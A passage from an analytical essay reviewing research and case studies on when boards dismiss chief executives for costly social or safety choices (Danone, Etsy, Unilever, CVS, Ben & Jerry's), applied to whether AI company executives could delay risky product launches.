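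An executive who spends on responsibility does not know whether next year will be good or bad. If the year is equally likely to fall one standard deviation above or below average, her risk of dismissal is about 3.6% a year with a low responsibility score and 4.5% with a high one, a difference many executives would accept.

Delaying a product for safety is riskier for a chief executive than the responsibility spending in Hubbard's sample. Responsibility scores in that sample did not predict returns, so the spending apparently did not cause the poor results for which boards punished executives. Holding back a company's main product directly reduces sales, which makes a bad year more likely and gives the board a reason to blame the chief executive for it.

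### Careful spenders or careful owners

*Is Corporate Social Responsibility an Agency Problem?*, a 2015 working paper, examined 1,111 American companies between 1996 and 2005 and found that poor share returns were more strongly linked to CEO dismissal at companies with high responsibility scores. A quarterly return of −10% raised the chance of dismissal by 1.1% at companies with a net score of zero and by 1.94% at companies with a positive score. This pattern could arise even if boards never blamed anyone for responsible spending.

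The working paper's explanation is that attentive owners want both profit and good conduct. An executive has limited time, so owners who reward her for good conduct also have to watch profits more closely, or she will neglect profits. On this account, her job is at risk because she works for the kind of owner who dismisses people for poor results, not because she spends responsibly. Companies with high scores also had fewer takeover defences and more frequent board meetings, which supports this explanation.

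The size of the effect is less certain. The sample has 599 departures classed as forced, or 2.8% per quarter, which is about 11% a year. In other studies, chief executives leave at close to that rate for all reasons combined, so the count probably includes many ordinary retirements.

In the working paper, responsibility scores did not change significantly after a change of chief executive, so successors apparently kept their predecessors' programmes. This bears directly on the replacement argument, but it is only partly encouraging. The programmes may have lasted because the owners wanted them, and a delay that the owners opposed would not have that support.

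In both studies, executives at the companies with the worst responsibility records also seem to have had some protection from poor results, as one would expect if some of them were entrenched. In the working paper, dismissal was unrelated to share returns at companies with more responsibility concerns than strengths. Hubbard and his co-authors found no clear link between returns and dismissal at companies with low scores.

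### When boards changed their minds

Boards have reacted differently to responsible spending at different times. *From a shareholder to stakeholder orientation* (Shin, Lee and Bansal, 2022) covers 217 large American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015, which changed chief executives 636 times, including 212 dismissals. It compares the 1990s, when American business leaders openly put shareholders first, with the years after the accounting fraud at Enron, the 2008 financial crisis and the BP oil spill.

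They measured results by return on assets relative to the industry, and estimated how much a result one standard deviation below the average raised the dismissal rate for different kinds of executive. Their responsibility measure, available only from the early 1990s, counted KLD strengths alone.

| Company | Rise in dismissal rate after weak results, 1992–2001 | Rise in dismissal rate after weak results, 2006–2015 |
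|---|---|---|
| Many responsibility strengths | 171.5% | 44.7% |
| Average responsibility strengths | 69.8% | 103.0% |
| Heavy job cuts | 15.3% | 101.5% |
| Rapid hiring | 197.2% | 8.05% |

In the 1990s, a chief executive whose company was doing badly was less likely to be dismissed if she had cut jobs and more likely to be dismissed if she had spent on social responsibility. By 2006–2015 both patterns had reversed. Shin and colleagues argue that directors often cannot tell why a company is doing badly, so they ask whether its chief executive did what respectable companies do. When opinion about that changed, spending on social responsibility stopped counting against her.

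This seems to contradict Hubbard's result, but the studies cover different years and use different scores. When Shin and colleagues subtracted weaknesses from strengths, as Hubbard had, high scores made poor results more likely to lead to a CEO's dismissal in the periods they examined between 1992 and 2007. The effect reversed only later, especially from 2010. Hubbard's data end in 2008, so they may cover the last years of the older attitude.

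The reversal would help cautious executives if it extends to AI. A delay that follows a published industry standard, for instance, should be easier to defend to a disappointed board than one based on the chief executive's own judgement. This inference rests on manufacturers' records that end in 2015, and opinion can change back. AI developers also disagree about how much caution is respectable, so their directors may not have a settled norm to apply.

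The scores also don't measure safety. Companies earn them for visible programmes, such as a community project or better employee benefits, and holding back a product may not affect them. Hubbard and his co-authors included a product category but found that no single category explained their result. Shin's main measure left out the product category. An executive who upsets shareholders with a charitable programme can usually shrink it the next year, but a company that misses a launch may permanently lose customers to a rival. Both studies therefore show how boards treat a secondary goal when profits disappoint, but only suggest how they would treat a costly refusal to launch a product.

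### Dismissal after harm

The evidence so far concerns executives whose boards think they spend too much on other people. An executive can also lose her job for spending too little, if the result is a scandal. Jenna Burke, in *Do Boards Take Environmental, Social, and Governance Issues Seriously?* (2022), found that boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives after negative media coverage of environmental, social and governance issues. The risk of dismissal gives even a purely selfish executive some reason to be careful.

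The incentive depends on the harm becoming public while the executive is still in office. If she releases an unsafe model and the harm takes three years to appear, she may have retired by then. But the cost of a delay appears in the next quarter's results, and everyone knows she ordered it.

Jenter and Lewellen studied 412 chief executives who were in office when a period of financial misconduct ended. The cases involved false accounts, shareholder lawsuits and backdated stock options. In the following years, 21% of these executives left each year, compared with 12% in other years. Of their departures, 49% counted as forced under Parrino's procedure, up from 22%.

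The extra departures happened almost entirely at companies with weaker share returns. When performance was very high, misconduct made no significant difference to turnover, and Jenter and Lewellen concluded that boards seem willing to forgive it if results are good enough. They studied misleading accounts, and directors might be less forgiving of a product that injures people. But if boards treat safety failures the same way, a reckless executive is least likely to be dismissed while her company is growing fastest, which is also when a rushed release can reach the most users.

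Recent figures on CEO exits for misconduct do not show whether the threat of dismissal deters careless releases. An executive's affair with a colleague and a decision to ignore test results may both count as misconduct, but dismissals for affairs do little to deter such releases. *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024* (Ewen, 2026) quotes Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks executive departures, as saying that misconduct cases are no longer only about "romance or morality" but about judgement, which suggests that many of them concern personal behaviour.

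### Activist investors

An activist investor buys a stake in a company to press for changes in its strategy or leadership. Mark DesJardine, Emilio Marti and Rodolphe Durand found in *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms* (2021) that activist hedge funds were more likely to target companies that signalled social responsibility. They argue that these funds see such signals as evidence of waste. Companies that advertise their caution may therefore attract the investors least willing to fund it.

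Chief executives are more likely to leave when an activist investor takes a large stake in their company. Jenter and Lewellen's data include 209 cases in which an activist passed 5% of a company's shares and had to disclose the stake. About 18% of chief executives left in the year of the disclosure, compared with 12% in other years, and 43% of the disclosure-year departures counted as forced. After adjusting for share returns, the researchers estimated that a disclosure in the current or previous year raised the chance of a departure caused by poor results from 6.3% to 11.9%.

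Other shareholders can have a similar effect by selling. When large institutions cut their combined stake in the company by at least ten percentage points in a year, the same chance rose from 6.3% to 10.1%.

Activists did not cause all of this increase. They choose companies that are already in trouble, and the targets in these data had trailed their industries by 17% over the previous three years, so some of the boards would have replaced their chief executive anyway. As with misconduct, an activist's arrival made no significant difference at companies with very high returns.

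The public record also leaves out some of activists' influence, because boards may act before a campaign begins. Fortune (2025) reported that the chief executives of Boeing, Nike, Stellantis and Hertz all left in 2024 before an active campaign began. It also reported that activists typically launch campaigns after six quarters of lagging performance. On that timetable, an otherwise successful company could delay a product by a month or two without attracting them. An executive who held back a major product for a year would be more likely to attract them, particularly if the company was already struggling.

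### Executives who gave way

Every study described so far starts with what happened to executives and looks back at what their companies did. If an executive wanted to delay a product but released it on time because she thought the board would fire her for the delay, the data show only that she kept her job and perhaps had a good year, just as they might for an executive who never had any doubts.

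These missing cases can make resistance look much safer than it is. In a hypothetical group of 100 chief executives whose safety teams recommend a delay, 80 have a 70% chance of being dismissed by their boards if they delay, and the other 20 have a 10% chance. If they all know their odds and only the 20 at lower risk delay, an average of two lose their jobs, and a researcher finds a dismissal rate of 10%. If all 100 had delayed, an average of 58 would have lost their jobs.

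The observed dismissal rate would be closer to the true risk if some executives delayed despite the danger to their jobs. If ten of the 80 do so, about seven are dismissed, and the researcher now finds nine dismissals among 30 delays, or 30%. That is still only about half the risk the whole group faced. The low dismissal rates in Taylor's work and elsewhere are therefore hard to interpret, since they may mean that boards tolerate a great deal or that executives rarely test that tolerance.

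If boards choose chief executives the way the principals in the delegation experiments did, some of the most cautious people never get the job and so don't appear in turnover records.

To measure the danger properly, a researcher would need a list of the times a safety team recommended a delay, what the chief executive did each time, and what happened to her afterwards. The times she overruled the team would matter as much as the others, but press reports will miss most of them because a launch that goes ahead on schedule is not news. Internal records could fill some of the gap. Jenter and Lewellen mention a study by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, who used private minutes of board meetings and found forced departures of chief executives that nobody could have identified from public information.

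Better records would still need careful reading, because effective protection can increase the number of dismissals. Among the 100 invented executives, only the 20 least likely to be dismissed delayed their products, and on average two of them lost their jobs. Suppose new contracts or voting rules reduce each executive's chance of being dismissed for delaying to 0.1. All 100 now delay their products, and on average ten lose their jobs.

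## Whether job security changes what executives do

Dismissal records don't include executives who wanted to delay a product but didn't because they feared losing their jobs. Researchers can study this effect indirectly by comparing executives who are hard to remove with those who are easy to remove. But companies do not grant protection at random. A company with a long-term outlook may both offer its chief executive a long contract and spend heavily on research, without one causing the other. An executive who already plans unpopular decisions may also bargain harder for severance.

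### Contracts that make dismissal expensive

In *CEO Contractual Protection and Managerial Short-Termism*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) studied severance agreements and fixed-term employment agreements, which prevent the company from firing the chief executive during the term without good cause. The sample covers 2,027 company-years between 1995 and 2008, all from S&P 500 companies with significant research spending.

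The researchers concentrated on years in which a company could avoid reporting lower earnings by cutting research. Suppose a company made $100 million before research costs last year, spent $20 million on research and reported $80 million. If it makes only $90 million before research costs this year, it can report $80 million again by cutting research to $10 million. In years like this, companies whose chief executives had contractual protection were 21.1 to 24.3 percentage points less likely to cut research. The American Accounting Association described this as lowering the probability by almost a quarter, which understates the relative drop, since a fall from 60% to 37%, for example, is more than a third.

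The difference was larger when the contract ran longer or promised more money. It was also larger in industries where chief executives face a greater threat of dismissal, and at companies with many short-term institutional shareholders. These results are consistent with the contracts working by making executives less afraid.

Because companies choose whom to protect, Chen and colleagues used two statistical corrections. One relies on an instrument, a variable that affects whether an executive gets a contract but has no other connection with research spending. The other, the Heckman method, first models which companies grant protection and then adjusts the comparison for that choice. Both need assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm. A company with long-term plans might well offer longer and more generous contracts, so even the link between a contract's strength and research spending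 doesn't prove that contracts affect spending.

strategy+business describes a study of more than 3,700 chief executives over 20 years, which found that companies invested less as the chief executive's contract neared its end, but were no more profitable as a result. Fear of losing the job is only one possible reason, since executives near the end of a term also want a renewal or a final bonus.

Pay can lead an executive to favor short-term results even when her job is safe. *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* examines share sales that follow the vesting of old grants, on dates that depend on awards made several years earlier. An increase in such sales from the lower to the upper quartile was associated with slower growth in research spending, by an amount equal to 4.6% of the average ratio of research spending to assets. Companies with more of these sales were also more likely to meet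 or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. An executive who can't be fired may still rush a release if she is about to sell stock.

By 2008, more than 80% of S&P 1500 companies also had contractual protection for their chief executives, according to *CEO contractual protection and debt contracting* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2017), so ordinary severance would not set an AI executive apart from her peers. Lenders seem to take these contracts into account. A 2016 draft of the same paper reports that loans to companies with protected chief executives contained more financial covenants, which are promises to keep profits or debt within set limits. If a contract gives an executive more freedom from her board, these covenants may take some of it away.

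Research spending is a poor measure of safety. Much of an AI developer's research budget pays for more capable models, and a chief executive who isn't worried about quarterly results might spend more on those. Chen and colleagues present the contracts as a way to encourage "long-term risky projects". A shareholder with a diversified portfolio may welcome such projects more than someone exposed to their risks would.

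### Takeover laws and the quiet life

Changes in the law avoid part of the selection problem, because most companies did not choose them. From the mid-1980s, American states passed business combination laws. These barred a hostile buyer from merging with its target or acquiring the target's assets for three to five years, unless the target's board had agreed beforehand. Buyers then often financed their bids by selling parts of the target, so the laws made hostile takeovers harder to pay for.

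Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used 224,188 yearly observations of manufacturing plants between 1976 and 1995 to study what managers did after states passed anti-takeover laws. Each law applies to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their plants are. For example, one plant in New York might belong to a company incorporated in Delaware and another to a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the Delaware company gained protection, but both plants had the same local economy. If wages then rose faster at the Delaware company's plant, New York's economy could not explain the difference.

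| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up 1.3% |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4% |
| Share of plants that the company closes or sells each year | Down 2.5 percentage points, from about 9% |
| Share of plants that the company opens or buys each year | Down 1.9 percentage points, from about 6.5% |
| Productivity rank within the industry | Down 1.3 percentiles |
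| Return on capital | Down 0.8 percentage points, from about 21% |

The protected companies closed fewer plants but also opened fewer, and they did not grow overall. This counts against the common theory that managers left to themselves will expand their companies. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers a quiet life. A secure manager can avoid closing plants, which means layoffs and arguments with unions, and can avoid opening them, which means finding a project and perhaps upsetting colleagues.

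Fewer closures could also be a sign of patience, but the timing of the fall in productivity suggests otherwise. In Stein's theory, managers who no longer fear a takeover stop sacrificing the future for this year's earnings, so their companies should eventually do better. Productivity instead fell most two years or more after the law, when those gains should have begun to appear. The drop in return on capital is less certain, since it shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers accounted for yearly changes that affected plants of different sizes differently.

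If the quiet-life interpretation is right, there is reason to doubt that job security will make executives more cautious. A chief executive who holds back a product has to argue with the sales staff, disappoint customers and explain herself to investors. If she wants to avoid trouble, she may use her security to let the launch go ahead. Protected managers did spend money on their own employees, with the largest pay rises going to white-collar staff, but the people whom an unsafe product injures are usually strangers to the executive.

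In the contract study, by contrast, among companies tempted to cut research, those with protected chief executives performed better afterwards. One possible reason for the difference is that contracts expire and still let the board dismiss an executive for good cause, whereas takeover laws have no expiry date. Another is that companies grant contracts where they expect them to help, while the laws covered most companies incorporated in the state, including those whose managers would not use the freedom productively.

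### What is wrong with the legal experiments

More than 40 later papers used takeover laws in a similar way. In *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, Karpoff and Wittry (2018) argued that such tests often mislead. They showed that adding better controls substantially changed the conclusions of nine earlier studies. Their earlier draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (2013, revised 2015), explains the problems in detail.

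One problem with studies of business combination laws is that many companies had takeover protection before those laws passed. Massachusetts had a very strong takeover law from 1976 until 1982, when a Supreme Court decision undid such laws. A researcher who looked only at the state's 1989 business combination law would treat 1976 to 1989 as a time of weak protection, even though companies were heavily protected for nearly half of it. Older laws of this kind had covered about 90% of the companies in a standard governance database that later came under business combination laws.

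Many companies also had their own takeover defences, so a new law may have added little. Some had lobbied for the law, and executives at the bus company Greyhound all but wrote Arizona's. Bertrand and Mullainathan knew this and thought it helped their case, because a law that one threatened company pushed through has little to do with other companies' circumstances. That is a fair point about the other companies, but the ones that lobbied are still in the data.

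Karpoff and Wittry repeated the basic tests for seven outcomes, including return on assets, capital spending and debt. With their controls, four of the seven effects of business combination laws lost statistical significance. Five of the seven effects came mainly from companies that had lobbied, and none was significant among companies with their own defences. These results weaken the quiet-life finding but do not directly refute it, because the seven outcomes did not include plant openings, plant closures or wages. Bertrand and Mullainathan's own results also give reason for caution. In the year before a law passed, the share of new plants at the companies it would cover was 1.7 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that these companies were already unusual before the law.

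The comparison group is also a problem. States passed their laws in different years, so the method partly compares companies newly covered by a law with companies already covered by one. Suppose a law makes wages 1% higher in its first year and 2% higher in every later year. State A passes it in 1987 and state B in 1988. In 1988 the law adds 1% to wages in B, but it also adds another 1% in A, so comparing the two shows no effect. With more complicated patterns, the estimated effect can even have the wrong sign.

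*State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* tests the statutes with a newer method designed for laws that take effect at different times, and finds little evidence that they reliably changed what companies did. The proposed explanation is the "shadow pill". A poison pill is a plan that lets other shareholders buy stock at a discount if a hostile buyer's stake grows too large, which makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. A board can usually adopt one quickly without asking shareholders, so a company without a pill in place still has most of the protection, and a takeover statute adds little.

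On this account, the statutes changed hardly anyone's job security, so the absence of effects does not show that job security is unimportant. A better test needs a law that did change it. *Shadow pills visible pill policy and firm value* (2026) uses state laws that made boards' right to adopt a poison pill more certain, on the view that these laws strengthened both visible and shadow pills.

### Permission to consider other people

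Another group of state laws, called constituency statutes, lets directors consider the interests of employees, customers and other stakeholders. In *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation*, Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016) used the states' different enactment dates to test whether companies became more inventive. The trade site I-Connect007 reports that companies under the statutes produced more patents, and that later patents cited each of those patents at least 6.3% more often. Kacperczyk attributes this to employees taking more risks when they feel better protected. If so, the effect came from employees' security rather than the chief executive's.

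Karpoff and Wittry count constituency statutes among the takeover laws, and these statutes let a board cite its employees' interests when it refuses a bid. Flammer and Kacperczyk's design is therefore open to some of the same objections. Julian Atanassov had found that companies produced fewer patents after states passed business combination laws. When Karpoff and Wittry re-examined his study with their own controls, the decline followed poison pill laws instead.

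So patents seem to increase after one kind of legal protection and decrease after another. The evidence is too weak to conclude that protected executives work harder when the law also mentions the people they might serve, because many states passed several of these laws within a few years of each other. Researchers still use the constituency statutes. Lu and Wei (2024), in *Stakeholder orientation and product market performance*, found that the statutes raised sales growth by 1.7%, and Plausibly Exogenous' *Stakeholders* (2025) lists a new study by Cumming, Lu, Xu and Yu that applies the same method to conflicts between shareholders and employees.

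Flammer and Bansal (2016) studied shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results, comparing companies where these narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. The two groups should be much alike, since a few votes decided the outcome. Companies that adopted the proposals invested more in research, employee relations and the natural environment, and their operating profits rose after two years. The proposals changed what executives were paid for but did not make their jobs more secure, which suggests that pay can lead executives to plan further ahead without any protection from dismissal.

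Owners may have good financial reasons to want executives to focus on the short term. Terry (2022) argues that short-term pressure disciplines managers and makes the company more valuable, but also reduces research whose benefits go largely to other people. If this argument extends to safety work that protects outsiders, owners acting in their own financial interest will keep the chief executive insecure, and job protection will have to come from someone else.

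### Injuries and recalls

The safety studies closest to this question examine pressure and pay. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, 2017) found that injury rates at American workplaces were higher at companies that had just met or slightly beaten analysts' earnings forecasts than at companies that had missed them or beaten them comfortably. A company that only just reaches its target is more likely to have strained to do so. The companies that just reached their forecasts also gave employees heavier workloads and made unusually deep cuts to discretionary spending.

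Busy years, which could raise both injuries and earnings, don't seem to explain the pattern, because companies that comfortably beat their forecasts should then have had high injury rates too. The pattern was weaker where unions were stronger and where a company's insurance premiums rose more steeply with injury claims. Neither makes a chief executive harder to dismiss. Such premiums make the company pay for injuries sooner, and a union gives workers a way to object before an injury happens.

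In their 2015 paper *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak found more product recalls at companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in stock options. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its holder gains as the share rises above that price but loses nothing more as it falls further below. Severance also reduces an executive's losses without reducing her gains, so it may make her more willing to launch careless projects as well as fund slow ones.

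The link between options and recalls was weaker for founders and for long-serving chief executives. Attachment to the company seems a more likely reason than job security, since Jenter and Lewellen found that founders were no less likely than others to be dismissed for poor results. Recalls are also an imperfect measure, because a conscientious company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

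### The standing of risk officers in banks

A chief executive can act on a danger, or a board can overrule her, only if someone reports it. In banks, the chief risk officer does much of this reporting. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a 2013 study of large American bank holding companies by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, measured the officer's standing with an index. The index covered whether the bank had such an officer, whether the officer ranked among its top executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

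Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less exposure to extreme losses, and better operating results and share returns. In data from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with less exposure to extreme losses the next.

A cautious bank may both value its risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. If caution explains both, raising the officer's pay at a reckless bank would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by measuring the index before the outcomes and adjusting for lasting differences between banks. These steps help, but they cannot rule out a change in the bank's attitude that affects both the officer's rank and its lending.

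The index also measures an officer's standing in the company more than their job security. A highly paid officer has easier access to the board but also more to lose by annoying the chief executive. Still, the result makes it plausible that a safety head at an AI company needs rank and a direct line to directors, and that protecting only the chief executive leaves out the safety head, who is most likely to bring her bad news.

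### How much follows the individual executive

Executives respond to contracts, laws and pay, but a separate line of research examines how much a company's conduct depends on who runs it. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed top managers as they moved from one company to another. If an executive spends her whole career at one company, researchers can't separate her influence from the company's own habits. Bertrand and Schoar found that individual managers explain a significant part of the differences in how companies invest, finance and organise themselves.

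Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith asked the same question about corporate social responsibility scores in *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). About 60% of the variation in scores was associated with the individual chief executive. Companies had lower scores when their chief executives owned unusually expensive houses, cars or boats. These purchases reflect the executive's own tastes rather than company policy, so this is fairly good evidence that character is related to the scores.

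A link between responsibility scores and individual executives does not show that a resolute executive can manage without safeguards, because boards may appoint people who already share their views. Suppose ten boards want caution, ten want speed, and each appoints a chief executive who agrees with it. Responsibility scores would follow the executives perfectly, and a statistician would attribute all the differences to them, even though the boards had determined how each company behaved. If one of the cautious executives had turned down the job, her board would have hired another cautious person and the company would have behaved the same way.

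In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce looked at chief executives who left for reasons the board had not chosen, such as death or illness. Investment and financing policies did not change unusually after these departures. They changed considerably when the board had deliberately replaced an executive, and more so when the board had a larger pool of candidates. The results suggest that executives have individual styles, but that boards foresee those styles and choose the one they want.

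Responsibility scores may follow the same pattern. In the working paper on responsibility as an agency problem, the scores did not change significantly when a new chief executive took over. That is hard to reconcile with an individual effect of 60%, unless boards tend to appoint successors who resemble their predecessors or some of the apparent individual effect is due to the company.

Richardson, Tuna and Wysocki (2003), in *Accounting for Taste*, studied 885 American companies that shared directors and found that individual directors also strongly explained differences in corporate policy. Here too, whoever controls the votes may have chosen the directors for their policy preferences.

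Most of these estimates also come from ordinary years and from executives who stayed long enough for researchers to observe a pattern, so a chief executive who refuses to launch a product and loses her job four months later barely affects the average.

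## Executives and boards outside AI who put a public purpose first

A well-documented case of an executive making an expensive refusal shows who objected, what powers they had and what happened next. An average across executives can hide such a case. Danone, Etsy, Unilever and CVS each put a public purpose ahead of some profit, or said they did. Two of their chief executives lost their jobs and two kept them. Outside investors held most of the votes in all four companies.

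### Danone and Etsy

Emmanuel Faber became chief executive of Danone, the French food company, in 2014 and later also its chair. In June 2020 its shareholders voted, with more than 99% in favor, to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status for companies that write social and environmental goals into their articles. Faber told the shareholders they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits, but the board dismissed him nine months later.

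The complaint against Faber was about financial results. Danone's shares lost more than a quarter of their value in 2020, while those of its larger rival Nestlé barely moved. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, called for new leadership. On 1 March 2021 the board offered a compromise: Faber would give up the chief executive's post but stay as chair. Two weeks later it removed him from both roles. The pandemic had hurt Danone's bottled water business, and nobody has shown how much of the shortfall, if any, came from its social goals. Faber had also announced up to 2,000 job cuts, which made him an awkward symbol of resistance to investors.

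Danone's new status did not protect Faber. It requires a committee to monitor the company's progress toward its goals, but that committee cannot appoint or dismiss anyone in management. Danone kept the status under his successor.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in 2015 at $16 a share. The nonprofit B Lab had certified it as a B Corp, a company that meets B Lab's social and environmental standards. Under its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, Etsy spent generously on staff benefits and environmentally friendly offices. By the spring of 2017 its growth had slowed and its shares had fallen to about $11. The investor black-and-white Capital, which owned roughly 2% of the shares, publicly complained about undisciplined spending. That May the board replaced Dickerson with Josh Silverman, one of its members.

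Etsy's staggered board did not protect Dickerson, because the directors themselves decided to replace him. Under Silverman, Etsy cut more than a fifth of its workforce and gave up its B Corp label rather than meet B Lab's requirement that it become a public benefit corporation. By the end of 2018 the share price had more than quadrupled. That supports the critics' view that Etsy could have been much more profitable, although part of the improvement came from charging sellers higher fees.

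### Unilever and CVS

Paul Polman became chief executive of Unilever, the consumer goods company, in 2009. He ended the company's quarterly profit reports and adopted a plan to reduce its environmental impact while it grew. In February 2017 Kraft Heinz, a food company known for severe cost-cutting, offered $143 billion for Unilever. Unilever refused, and Kraft Heinz withdrew two days after the offer became public. Polman stayed until the end of 2018.

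It helped Polman that Unilever's shareholders had earned good returns under him, that the offer was only about 18% above the market price, and that Warren Buffett, one of Kraft Heinz's main backers, disliked hostile takeovers. Even so, Unilever made concessions, promising within two months to buy back €5 billion of shares, raise its dividend by 12%, sell its margarine business and increase its operating margin to 20% by 2020. This response fits well with Stein's theory that managers who fear a takeover favour current earnings. Polman kept his job and his environmental plan, but he had less room to spend on the plan if profits fell short.

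CVS, the American pharmacy chain, is the clearest case of the four because it gave up a profitable product. In February 2014 its chief executive, Larry Merlo, announced that its shops would stop selling tobacco, which CVS expected to reduce sales by about $2 billion a year, or about 1.6% of its revenue. It stopped that September, a month early. Merlo stayed until he retired in 2021, and the policy has remained in place since.

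The refusal also suited the company's strategy. CVS was expanding its clinics and managing prescriptions for employers and insurers, and selling cigarettes made it a less convincing partner in health care. An AI company that withholds its main model gives up far more than the 1.6% of revenue that CVS gave up, and may have no other business that would benefit.

CVS's main rivals went on selling tobacco, so the case also tests the argument that refusing to do something is pointless if somebody else will do it. Researchers at CVS, which had an interest in the result, later found that cigarette purchases from all retailers fell by about 1% in states where the chain had a large share of the pharmacy market. Most smokers evidently bought their cigarettes elsewhere, but some bought fewer.

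| Executive | Results at the time | Protection | What happened to the executive | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faber, Danone | Falling sales and share price | A legal purpose, with a committee that only monitors | The board dismissed him | Danone kept its legal purpose |
| Dickerson, Etsy | Slower growth, shares below their first price | A staggered board | The board replaced him | Etsy cut jobs and gave up its B Corp label |
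| Polman, Unilever | Good long-term returns | The board's support and a reluctant bidder | He stayed almost two more years | The plan continued, with a higher profit target |
| Merlo, CVS | Growing sales | The board's support | He stayed seven years | CVS still sells no tobacco |

The executives with good results kept their jobs and those with poor results lost them, as the statistical studies of dismissal and social spending would predict. None of the four had a safeguard strong enough to keep investors from simply asking the board to stop a policy, so these cases do not show what would happen if investors wanted a policy stopped and lacked that option.

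### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded in Vermont in 1978, had that kind of safeguard, at least on paper. The founders used the company to support progressive causes, but by 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak. In 2000 its board accepted Unilever's offer of $43.60 a share. Cohen and a group of investors had proposed to take the company private at $38 a share, according to *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025).

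To acquire Ben & Jerry's, Unilever agreed that a separate board would guard the company's purpose. Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the terms in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Nine of the board's 11 seats belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors. Unilever could remove one of these directors only if a majority of them asked. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block the chief executive's decisions about who could use the trademark if it reasonably judged them inconsistent with the brand's integrity. It had similar powers over new products, product standards and marketing, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing in the company's later dispute with Unilever.

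Unilever kept control of finances, operations and everything else that the agreement did not give to the board. It also appointed and removed the chief executive, after consulting one or two of the board's members in good faith. The executive who had to carry out the board's decisions so depended on Unilever for his job, even though the directors who guarded the mission were very hard to remove.

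For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, on which the local economy depended. The board objected that the closure would be inconsistent with the social mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. That account comes from the board's own court papers. The directors also say they resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones.

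Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, thought the deal differed from other purchases of socially responsible companies because the board was permanent. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," the Ben & Jerry's Foundation quotes him as saying.

### The decision on Israeli sales

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The licence was due to expire at the end of 2022. The board objected to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, but Israeli law did not allow Zinger to refuse customers there while serving the rest of the country. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position.

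At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's shares. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who was buying Unilever shares, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Jope announced his retirement in September 2022.

The boycott's cost to Unilever's shareholders is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that the company's market value fell by almost $10 billion over a very short period, but add that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, which leaves more time for other causes. Investors were also angry about Jope's failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK, so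 his departure is weak evidence of what the boycott cost.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, in Israel and the settlements, for as long as he liked. The board had wanted to end those sales but could no longer do so by withholding a licence. The board sued Unilever the next month and settled in December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to evaluate the chief executive partly on how well he cooperated with the board, according to the directors' later court filing. It also agreed to fund donations to human rights groups.

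### The removal of David Stever

In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked four attempts to call for a ceasefire in Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members (Fortune, 2024). Unilever denied the claims. In one of the disputes, an arbitrator had already found that Unilever acted reasonably when it refused to fund two groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal.

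In March 2025, Ben & Jerry's board added a claim to its lawsuit against Unilever, alleging that Unilever had announced the removal of chief executive David Stever on 3 March because of his commitment to the social mission, not his performance. DairyReporter's *Unilever ‘attempting to remove’ Ben & Jerry’s CEO* (2025) describes the board's complaint that it had only four days for consultation, although Unilever said it had been considering the change for more than four months. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

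If the board's account is true, Stever's is the closest of these cases to an executive losing his job for supporting the company's stated purpose. But the merger agreement would have given him little protection even if Unilever had followed it exactly. It required Unilever only to consult the board's committee, not to obtain its consent, so Unilever could have consulted for a month and then removed him.

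### How the independent directors lost their seats

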